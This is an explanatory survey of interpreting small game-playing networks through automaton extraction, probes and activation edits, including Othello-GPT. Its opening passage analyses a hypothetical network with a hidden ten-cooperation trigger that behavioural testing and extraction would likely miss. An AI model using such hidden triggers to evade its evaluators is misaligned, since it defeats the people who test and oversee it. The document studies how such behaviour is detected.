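Without the counterexample, the tester has to find the trigger by chance. Only one of the 1,024 possible ten-round histories exposes it. A tester who picks histories at random has a 22 per cent chance of finding the trigger in 256 attempts, and needs 710 attempts for a 50 per cent chance and 3,067 for a 95 per cent chance. Each additional round in the trigger roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, so a trigger of thirty cooperations would take hundreds of millions. Longer matches help somewhat because the run can start anywhere. About 4.4 per cent of random 100-round histories contain ten cooperations in a row.

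Random play is a poor way to find this trigger. An opponent who always cooperates exposes it in eleven rounds, so a tester with a collection of standard opponents would probably find it. But if the trigger were an arbitrary sequence of ten opening moves, standard opponents would be unlikely to play it, and the tester might have to try all 1,024 sequences.

Random testing supports a statistical claim, but only about the kind of histories that the tester sampled. If a proposed machine agrees with the network on 3,000 random ten-round histories, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than one in a thousand such histories. That claim would be true of tit-for-tat and the network with the trigger, yet against an opponent who keeps cooperating, the two play differently in every match from round 11 onwards.

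### Extracting machines from recurrent networks

Researchers extracted state machines from recurrent networks long before anyone applied L* to them. Earlier methods divided the space of hidden-unit values into regions and treated each region as a state. Cutting each unit's range into equal intervals works for very small networks, but with 32 units, even two intervals per unit produce 2³² (about 4.3 billion) regions. Clustering the recorded values avoids creating so many regions, but the researcher must choose the number of clusters beforehand. If there are too few, states that behave differently will be merged.

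Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, combined such regions with L*. Membership queries are simple, because the researcher runs the network on the history. For equivalence queries, they compare the machine that L* proposes with a second, rougher machine built from the network's hidden states:

1. All hidden states start in a single region.
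2. A search follows short histories through both machines, checking the network's output as it goes.
3. If the machines conflict, running the network on the disputed history shows which one is wrong.
4. If the L* machine is wrong, the history goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, a classifier splits one of them in two, and the search restarts.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network itself has produced the conflicting output. Each state in the final machine is also there because of a concrete input, so the method doesn't add spurious complexity. Weiss and colleagues applied it to networks with perfect training and test accuracy on simple formal languages. The method produced inputs that some of these networks misclassified, which showed that they had not learned the intended rule.

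Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network. The search stops extending a history when it reaches a region it has already explored. With the ten-cooperation trigger, the early regions might separate only "the opponent has just defected" from everything else. The search would then accept tit-for-tat after examining histories of at most two moves. For some networks, the process instead runs for a long time and produces more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues stop it at a time or size limit and keep the last machine from L*. The method also requires access to hidden units, so someone who can only play against the network can't use it.

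### Extracting machines from game policies

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, adapted extraction to networks that choose actions in games. They record a trained recurrent network's hidden states and processed observations during play. They then train two small networks, one to compress and reconstruct the hidden states and the other to do the same for the observations. Each unit in the compressed version can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, so eight units allow at most 6,561 codes.

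Koul and colleagues insert these compressors into the original network, so that its memory must pass through the codes from one step to the next. If this harms performance, they train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. They then run it, list every code that occurs, and record which code follows which. Finally, they use a standard procedure to merge states that can be swapped without changing the network's actions.

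They tested the method on artificial tasks whose correct state machines they knew. In each, a player had to choose the action that matched a hidden mode, using current observations, an internal count of time steps, or both. The networks had eight recurrent units. After compression and any retraining, all of them played perfectly except one, which scored 98 per cent on the task that needed both observations and memory. It played perfectly with either compressor alone, so the loss came from their combined errors.

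Koul and colleagues then applied the method to six Atari games. For Pong, a machine with three memory states and ten types of observation played perfectly. The machines extracted for some other games showed that the network made no meaningful use of memory and only reacted to the screen, while in others the network followed a fixed sequence of actions without meaningfully using the screen. Watching the network play would not have made this obvious, because a memorised sequence can look like skilful reaction.

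Merging equivalent states can discard information that a reader wants. A network might have one state for "this opponent always defects" and another for "this opponent plays grim and I have already provoked it". It defects for ever in both, so minimisation merges them, and the reader can no longer see that the network distinguished the two opponents. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) raised this problem in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Their method starts from the unminimised machine and simplifies it while preserving the policy's main decision points. Across seven Atari games and three control tasks, they report insights that earlier analyses had missed.

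The extracted machine contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded play. If no opponent in those recordings cooperated ten times in a row, the machine would have no entry for the trigger. A decision tree or short program distilled from recorded play has the same limitation.

### Why a deployed system doesn't answer equivalence queries

Answering an equivalence query exactly requires either a complete description of the network's behaviour or a way to compare the network with the proposed machine on infinitely many histories. Anyone with the complete description wouldn't need to extract anything. A deployed system supplies only its next move in the match it is playing.

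Even membership queries assume that the tester can restart the match. If the network plays grim, it responds to a single defection by playing D in every later round, so the tester can no longer find out how it would have responded to continued cooperation. L* avoids this by starting each query from round 1, which is possible with a copy of the network but may not be with a system in use.

A limit on the number of states would make equivalence testable. If the network has at most n states and the proposed machine has m, any disagreement must appear on some history of at most n + m − 2 moves. Comparing tit-for-tat, which has two states, with the trigger network, which has twelve, would mean checking 8,191 histories of up to twelve moves. But the number of hidden units doesn't provide such a limit. For example, the one-unit player with w = 0.99 plays the same moves as grim for 70 rounds before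 it forgives.

Crayton (2026) compared a language model's reading of weights with what a tester could learn from behaviour. Crayton calls automaton extraction solved when an equivalence oracle (something that answers equivalence queries) is available, but left the oracle out because a deployment has none. The baseline was a simple search over machines that was given the correct number of states, and it recovered all eight test machines with 256 queries. Crayton describes this baseline as a floor and names the method of Weiss and colleagues as stronger, but doesn't report running that method. L* found the correct machine for grim after five membership queries, though it needed an equivalence query to confirm the result, so 256 may greatly overstate the number of queries a good tester would need for the simplest strategies.

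## Recording hidden units: what a network represents about its opponent and its rewards

Recording a network's hidden units may reveal distinctions that a minimised state machine leaves out, such as whether the network can tell an unconditional defector from a provoked grim player. A researcher plays the network against known opponents, saves the activations after each round, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact such as the opponent's type from them. If the probe succeeds on new matches, a simple calculation can extract that fact from the activations.

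### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a yes-or-no fact, the usual probe is a logistic regression,

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per unit, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability. Fitting the probe leaves the network's own weights alone. It adjusts only w and b, to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability the probe gave to the right answer). The same loss works for facts with more than two values, as in the probes for Othello squares in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025). Most experience with probes comes from language research, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews their promises and shortcomings there.

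Accuracy means little without a baseline, because a probe that always answers "tit-for-tat" is right 90 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of opponents play tit-for-tat. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which applies probes to policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses the score

(acc − maj) / (1 − maj),

where acc is the probe's accuracy on new data and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect.

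The one-unit grim player from earlier shows how misleading even a near-perfect score can be. Its activation h counts the opponent's defections. Suppose half of its opponents always defect and the other half toss a coin each round. After ten rounds, h is 10 against every defector, but against a coin-tosser it reaches 10 only once in 1,024 matches. A probe that answers "defector" when h is above 9.5 is almost always right. Other sources of the same information do just as well:

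| What the probe reads after ten rounds | Best accuracy | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grim player's unit (w = 1) | 99.95% | 0.999 |
| The same unit with an arbitrary weight (w = 0.6) | 99.95% | 0.999 |
| A plain count of the opponent's defections | 99.95% | 0.999 |
| The opponent's last move | 75% | 0.5 |

With w = 0.6, a threshold of 2.48 separates the two types. The probe's success therefore had nothing to do with training, since almost any unit that accumulates its input would work. The unit's value also gives no information that a person couldn't get by counting moves. Probing an untrained network would test whether training matters, and probing the raw input would test whether the hidden unit adds anything to the moves themselves. The input probe should use the whole history, because a comparison with the last move alone would make the hidden unit look far more informative than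 it is.

Researchers also have to choose test data carefully, because activations from neighbouring rounds of a match resemble each other. A probe trained on round 30 may do well on round 31 merely by recognising the match. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids the equivalent problem in language models by putting all the activations from one question in the same fifth of the data, and testing each fifth with a probe trained on the other four. A stricter version for games would hold back whole opponents, since a probe for "this opponent retaliates" should work on retaliators that were not in its training data.

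Shuffled labels test whether the probe is memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced a version called control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To apply it here, the researcher might give each opponent a random label and train a second probe to predict it. Since the labels are meaningless, the second probe can beat chance only by memorising them. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to such a task is to memorise the labels and guess on anything new. If the probes are tested on held-out opponents, the second probe can therefore only guess, and selectivity adds little to the ordinary score.

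A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose one hidden unit stores the player's last move and another stores the opponent's. Together they contain everything Pavlov needs, since its next move depends only on whether those two moves matched. But matching is an exclusive-or, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A later layer of the network could still compute whether they matched.

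### A network trained on matching pennies

In matching pennies, each of two players picks one of two sides of a coin. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Ostrow, Yang and Seo, in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, trained a recurrent network to play this game against many programmed opponents, then recorded its hidden units. They defined 503 opponents in eight classes, three of which they used in training:

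| Opponent class | How it chooses | Best possible win rate | In training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear combination | Randomly, with odds set by recent choices and outcomes | above 0.5 | yes |
| Choice tracker | Exploits biases in the network's past choices | 0.5 | yes |
| Pattern | Repeats a sequence of one to six moves | 1 | yes |
| Choice and outcome tracker | Exploits biases in past choices and outcomes | 0.5 | no |
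| Bandit | Favours one side, with odds redrawn every 50 to 75 rounds | p, the odds drawn | no |
| Softmax learner | Learns each side's value and plays the better one more often | above 0.5 | no |
| ε-greedy learner | Learns each side's value and plays the better one with probability 1 − ε | 1 − ε | no |
| Mimic | Copies the network's move from one to five rounds earlier | 1 | no |

The network has 128 LSTM units, which are recurrent units with gates that control what they retain. Its only inputs are its own last choice and whether it won. It was trained with advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method in which the network also learns to estimate its future reward. During training, the opponent changed every 150 rounds and always came from the 310 members of the three training classes. The network received no signal identifying its opponent.

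The trained network earned about as much against each of the eight classes as networks trained on one class alone, and more than an untrained network. Against opponents it could beat more than half the time, it adapted within about 20 rounds of a change, and this adaptation takes place in its activations.

Ostrow and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to those activations, using 22,500 rounds of play against the three training classes. The probe identified the opponent's class with 95 per cent accuracy after 20 rounds and 100 per cent after 50. If the three classes were equally common, guessing would give 33 per cent, so 95 per cent corresponds to a chance-corrected score of about 0.93. The probe was still accurate when the training classes returned after the network had played 450 rounds against other opponents. This is a better test than the one on later rounds of the same 150-round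 blocks, though they don't specify whether the returning opponents were individuals already used to fit the probe.

Ostrow and colleagues don't report probing the raw input, probing an untrained network, or training a probe on shuffled labels. The input probe would be the most informative, because their probe could partly be detecting how often the network wins rather than how the opponent chooses. A network that plays well wins nearly every round against a pattern, about half against a choice tracker, and something in between against many linear-combination opponents. Win rate probably can't explain the whole result, since 50 rounds are too few to separate a choice tracker from an opponent that is only slightly exploitable, and the probe made no errors by then, but nobody has measured how much it explains.

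An earlier conference poster on the project offers a partial substitute for the untrained-network control. Ostrow (2022), in *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*, reports 96 per cent accuracy and a significant correlation, across training, between how well a probe could identify the opponent and how adaptively the network played. The opponent's class was therefore easier to decode at some points in training than at others. But better play also makes win rates differ more between opponents, so the correlation doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. A cleaner control would feed the trained network's recorded matches into an untrained one and probe both.

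The researchers also changed the activations directly. Let the rows of W be the directions that the probe uses, adjusted to be perpendicular and of length one. They replaced the network's state s with

s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws),

where ĉ is the position of a different opponent along those directions. The result is that Ws′ = ĉ, and everything else in the state stays the same. These directions are also perpendicular to the one that determines the next move, so the edit can affect play only through later updates of the hidden units. After it, the network's reward fell to the level of random play.

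This is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than any accuracy figure, but general damage to the network's state could also lower the reward. Ostrow and colleagues report no comparison with an equally large change in a random direction. They also measured only the reward and the probe's accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the network began to play the best reply to the opponent whose position it was given. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each edit with a random one of the same size and tests whether the action changes to the predicted one.

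### How the network handles opponents it has never met

Ostrow and colleagues then looked at where the 193 unseen opponents fall among the familiar ones in activation space. After the network had played 50 rounds against an opponent, they fed it 64 three-round sequences of choices and outcomes and averaged the resulting activations. Averaging removes most of the effect of the latest few rounds and leaves one point per opponent.

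They propose two ways the network might reuse its training. In template matching, it treats a new opponent as a particular opponent from training, so the points for the two should be close together. In interpolation, it recognises a familiar kind of opponent with unfamiliar settings. To test for interpolation, they found the linear-combination strategy that best predicted the new opponent's moves, and measured the distance between that strategy's point and the new opponent's. In either test, a distance of up to 1 counted as a match.

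By these criteria, 129 of the 193 unseen opponents were template matches. Ostrow and colleagues labelled another 42 as extrapolation because they were far from both kinds of reference point, which leaves at most 22 for interpolation. The large share of template matches partly reflects the choice of opponents, because two of the five unseen classes, the choice and outcome tracker and the softmax learner, produced activations very similar to those for the training classes.

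The network's hidden states against unseen opponents were unusual but not wholly new. The ten directions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activations against training opponents also accounted for roughly 92 per cent against unseen ones. But about half of the states against unseen opponents lay in regions that contained less than 5 per cent of the training states. Ostrow and colleagues only tentatively suggest that the network extends what it learned to these opponents, because their method fits a flat subspace and the familiar states may lie on a curved surface.

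Distances between activations don't prove that the network plays the same strategy against both opponents. A direct test would be to start the network from each of the two averaged states, give it identical histories, and compare its moves. If the template-matching explanation is correct, training gave the network a set of responses to particular opponents, and a new opponent triggers one of them.

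### Inferring opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The evidence for the Prisoner's Dilemma comes mainly from how agents play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round matches. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against a randomly drawn opponent with five fixed probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. Agents had to infer from the history which kind of opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers instead gave them the opponent's identity or its five probabilities at the start, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The figures cover ten training runs.

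Weis and colleagues explain this as a chain of effects. An agent that adapts to its opponent during a match can be extorted, meaning that the opponent can use rewards and punishments to make it cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt, so it isn't pushed this way. The researchers tested the steps separately, for example by freezing an adaptive agent and showing that a new agent learned to extort it. The agents' play depends on who the opponent is, so their activations probably contain information about the opponent, but the experiments don't show what that information is or which units hold it.

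*Opponent Modeling and Value of Information in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares how well different types of network score against programmed Prisoner's Dilemma opponents. With the same training budget, a recurrent network outscored two small transformers, which process a whole history at once. The transformers scored almost the same as a simple network that saw only cooperation rates. Tit-for-tat, which learns nothing, scored nearly as well as the recurrent network and better than either transformer, so a good score in this game is weak evidence that a network has identified its opponent. The recurrent network's advantage came mostly from opponents that retaliate or adapt, so a search for opponent information in its hidden units might start with games against those opponents.

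A failed replication shows how a network can manage without information about its opponent. *Knowing one's opponents*, a bachelor's thesis project by van der Toorn and Yorke-Smith, added an encoder to a Prisoner's Dilemma player, meant to compress the match so far into a short description of the opponent. The descriptions of tit-for-tat and of an unconditional defector overlapped, which they had not done in the original study, and the player without an encoder did as well or better.

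This may be because the player could already see both moves from the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. Under the thesis's payoffs, tit-for-tat earns 50 points from 25 rounds against itself and −1 against the defector. The average, 24.5, is the score the thesis treats as optimal. A network trained only on these two opponents could reach that score without storing anything about them beyond the last move.

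IPD-Interp (*Neural Network Interpretability for Prisoner's Dilemma*), an unreviewed GitHub project by the user idilks, attempts to label individual neurons in evolved networks of 5 to 200 neurons. It records each neuron's activity as the network plays against standard strategies and relates that activity to 17 features of the match. GPT-4 then explains the neuron in terms of concepts such as retaliation and forgiveness. The project's description gives no measure of how accurate these explanations are. The features also appear to be the same 17 that Harper and colleagues used as inputs to their networks. If so, a neuron's correlation with them partly duplicates information in its incoming weights.

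### A network trained to model other agents

An older line of work trains a network to observe other agents and report what kind they are, which none of these players had to do. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that observes agents moving around small grids and predicts what they will do next. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to represent other people's beliefs, desires and intentions. One part of the network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to describe the agent's character. A second part processes the current episode, and a third uses both results to predict behaviour.

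In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines how predictable the agents in a population are. The correct prediction is then a matter of arithmetic. After N observed actions, of which n were "left", the probability that the next one is "left" is

(α + n) / (5α + N).

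Before any observation, the probability of a move to the left is 0.2. With α = 0.01, most agents strongly prefer one action, and a single observed move to the left raises the probability to 0.96. With α = 3, the same move raises it only to 0.25. After training on 1,000 agents from one population, the network made predictions close to the formula's. On a different population, it made the errors that the formula makes with the wrong α.

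In this experiment, the observer's weights store general information about the population of agents, and its activations store information about the particular agent it is observing. Similarly, a trained game player's weights could reveal the range of opponents it met in training, but only a recording of its hidden units could reveal which of them it takes its current opponent to be. That information is easier to find in the observer because its designers gave the description of an agent a separate place in the network.

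### Expected rewards and payoffs

Later experiments in *Machine Theory of Mind* had the observer infer other agents' goals from their behaviour. Few studies decode a player's own expected reward from its hidden units, and we found none that do so for a small network playing a repeated matrix game.

A probe for payoffs needs examples in which the payoffs vary, but a network usually trains and plays under a single payoff matrix. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar problem with a Llama-3 model that defected on all 100 test prompts, and it no longer reports a signal for the equilibrium action that an earlier version had claimed. Pooling networks trained on different payoffs would supply the variation, but a probe fitted to one network's units doesn't transfer to another's, because the order of units is arbitrary. A workable experiment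 would change the payoffs from match to match without announcing them, so that the network had to infer them from its rewards.

Expected future reward varies during play, but an actor-critic network outputs an estimate of it, so finding that estimate in the hidden units mostly confirms that training worked. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a probe for this estimate in a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. The paper suggests that the probe is probably counting the squares the agent will step on, a number that almost fully determines the estimate. If so, the probe is evidence about the network's plan rather than evidence of a separate representation of reward.

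*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) uses a simpler label: whether a reward occurs in a given state of an Atari game. It tests how well a pretrained network's features predict this label in order to rate how useful the features are. The screen may already show that a reward is imminent, so accurate prediction wouldn't imply that the network represents rewards themselves.

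*SkyNet* (2026) reports linear probes of a card-playing agent on 44,179 decisions from 150 games. It scores the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For the best version of the agent, which had extra training to predict hidden aspects of the game, the probe reached 0.168 on the total of the opponent's hidden cards. On the true score advantage, the quantity closest to a payoff, the probe scored −0.334 for that version and −1.062 for the ordinary one. Both are worse than guessing the average, so a linear probe couldn't recover the score advantage from either.

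*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether a language model's answer will earn a reward, and reports that a small set of "value neurons" encodes the expected value. The probe is trained to make each prediction match the one at the next step, and only the last prediction match the actual reward. The paper uses this method instead of training the probe to predict the final reward directly, because a direct probe could succeed just by recognising which questions are easy.

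An opponent's payoffs are harder to decode than its strategy. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play two-action matrix games against an opponent of one of two types. When the prompt stated each type's strategy, probes of the larger models identified the type with over 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type used a different strategy in each of two kinds of round. In the hardest condition, the types differed only in their payoff matrices, so the model had to work out what each matrix implied about play and compare that with the opponent's moves. Accuracy was no better in this condition, and for some models it was close to chance.

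### Why a decodable fact may go unused

The grim player stores the number of defections but acts only on whether there has been at least one. In the example with defectors and coin-tossers, it defects in round 11 against every defector and 1,023 of every 1,024 coin-tossers. A probe can tell the two types apart almost perfectly, but the difference has practically no effect on the network's play.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, deliberately created the same situation in networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only training examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and then probed the networks for tense. The probe was 82.8 per cent accurate on one recurrent network and 82.9 per cent accurate on a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. Guessing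 would have given 50 per cent.

Most of that information came from the input. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced the pretrained word representations with random ones, accuracy for the same type of network fell from about 82 to 61 per cent. Similarly, if a designer gives a game-playing network running totals of cooperation and defection, its hidden units will probably reflect those totals whether or not it needs them to play well. In separate tests on artificial data, networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added as random noise.

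Sobotka and colleagues measured how much decodable information their language models failed to use. They calculated the best reply to the opponent's strategy as decoded by the probe, and compared its payoff with the model's. The calculated reply did better in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4 per cent of the way from random to optimal play, and acting on the decoded strategy would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap.

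The probe, rather than the model, may have computed some of this unused knowledge. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the raw game information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a frequency of past moves. The model may therefore have only stored the history, with the frequency computed by the probe. The same predictor stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), so the model had done some of the inference in those cases.

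Pushing the activations along the probe's direction for a different opponent strategy moved the model's choices closer to those it made when it really faced that strategy in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. So the information the probe detects has some influence on the model's moves, but much less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

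## Changing the network from inside: Othello and Sokoban

In an intervention, a researcher changes one part of a network while it runs and compares the moves with and without the change. If a probe has found something the network uses, the researcher should be able to predict how changing it will affect the moves. Most of the detailed work concerns two networks, one that continues games of Othello and one that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Both are far larger than the Prisoner's Dilemma players discussed so far, but researchers still have a right answer to compare against, because a program can compute the true board after any list of Othello moves and check any Sokoban plan.

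### An edit worked by hand

The two-unit network that plays Pavlov is a simple example. It defects when a − 2b is above 0.5. After the opponent defects once, a is 1 and b is 0, so a − 2b is 1. A researcher who suspects that a − 2b records whether the opponent has defected an odd number of times can test this by lowering it to 0. If the researcher is right, the network should then play as if that defection had never happened.

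| Edit after one defection | a | b | a − 2b | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | defect |
| Add −0.2 to a and 0.4 to b | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | cooperate |
| Add 0.4 to a and 0.2 to b | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 | defect |

Moving the activations along the suspected direction changes the next move. It also changes later moves as predicted, because both units' updates depend only on a − 2b. Moving the activations the same distance at right angles to that direction changes no moves, so the effect depends on the edit's direction, not just its size.

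Edits can also confirm that a network doesn't use something it stores. Lowering the one-unit grim player's count of defections from 7 to 3 changes none of its moves.

Ablation is a cruder edit that sets a unit to zero or to its average value. It tests whether the network's play depends on the unit. But ablating a unit can worsen play for many reasons, so it reveals less about what the unit represents.

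### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares far from where the new disc was placed.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network keeps 512 numbers for each move, and every layer adds to their values. Attention heads copy information from earlier moves to later ones, and hidden units then process it.

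The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, without receiving a board or the rules. Because the moves were random, the games contained no strategy or player habits for it to learn. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which is a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the rest still made illegal choices only 0.02 per cent of the time in full testing, so memorised games can't explain its accuracy.

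### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the other player ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect.

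| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 63.0% | 0.4% |

The 63 per cent is worse than always answering "empty", so Li and colleagues' figures are the better guide to how well a probe can do on an untrained network.

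The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't work out a disc's color from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and s match, which is the same exclusive-or problem that a linear probe faces with Pavlov. If the four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting logistic regression on m and s gives each a weight of zero and does no better than chance.

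The measured errors fit this explanation. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes in the study were wrong 20.4 to 23.1 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

The blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how the new labels came about. One hidden unit responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This is a single condition if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

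A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

### Editing the represented board

To test whether the network uses its board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time:

1. They ran the network on a partial game up to a middle layer and chose a disc whose colour they wanted to change.
2. They adjusted the activations x for the latest move until the non-linear probe reported the altered board. Each adjustment was x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures the difference between the probe's answer and the altered board, and α sets the step size.
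3. They ran the next layer. It partly restored the old board, because it still drew on unedited information, so they repeated the adjustment after every remaining layer.
4. They compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with one addition, x′ = x + αp, where p is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. They still did this at several layers. Each experiment in the table below used 1,000 cases. The errors include both moves wrongly included and moves wrongly omitted.

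| Edit | No edit | Adjusting with a non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Change a colour to give an unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 | not tested | Li and colleagues |

Both lists contain N moves, so errors come in pairs, with one omission for each wrong inclusion. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means at least 95 per cent of cases had none. The unreachable boards are a demanding test because no legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned the right moves from similar examples. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported near-perfect edits.

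Neither main paper reports edits in random directions. This matters less here than for the matching-pennies network, because random damage would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for a different board specified by the researcher.

Being able to decode the board from a network doesn't guarantee that editing it will control the network's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same kind of experiment on smaller networks. A one-layer network chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and its only layer encoded the board about as well as the first layer of the larger networks, but editing that board did not control its moves. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the full-sized network did.

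Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in the network's internal representation of the board, one at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. This is consistent with the second network having learned some strategy, but the evidence is a few example boards, and that network's top choice of move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time.

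The board representation also appears in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they learn both the board and the moves. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on several variants of the game at once, with different rules or move symbols. The networks mostly used the same board representation across variants, and interventions based on one variant also worked on others.

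### How the network might compute the board

The edits show how changing the network's internal board changes the moves it predicts, but not how the network computes that board from a list of moves.

Nanda and colleagues solved the easiest part of this by reading the weights. Once someone has played on a square, it stays occupied, so the network only has to look for that square's symbol in the list of moves. The researchers multiplied the weights that carry a move's symbol through the attention heads of the first layer, and compared the result with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The heads therefore write something close to "not empty" for each square that someone has played on. A probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before those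 heads run and 98.9 per cent after.

The researchers did read the weights here, but they had already found the direction for "empty" by fitting a probe to activations. They used the weights to explain how the network computes whether a square is empty.

Disc ownership is harder because it depends on every capture so far. A person would update the board after each move and use the result for the next, but Othello-GPT can't do that for a whole game. Each layer can use only what the previous layer computed for earlier moves, so a chain of updates can't be longer than the number of layers. Nanda and colleagues note that updating move by move through the longest game, which has 60 moves, would take 60 layers, and the network has eight.

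They found a direction that records which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc lowered the average error on the corresponding altered board from 1.686 to 0.486. The network therefore uses information about recent captures, though this edit was less effective than changing the disc's owner directly.

### One board algorithm or many local rules

Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed that Othello-GPT computes the board by adding up many independent rules, each tied to particular squares, rather than by following a single procedure. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, quotes a name for this account, "a bag of heuristics". In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) set out to extend Lin and colleagues' work and cite one of its examples. A hidden unit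 in an early layer follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player.

The rule is correct when the move to A4 captures the discs on B4 and C4. But it doesn't check who owned them or whether there is a disc on D4. If D4 is empty and the move to A4 was legal because of a capture along another line, the rule gives the wrong answer and other units have to correct it. The rule also applies only to those squares, so the same capture one row down needs a separate rule.

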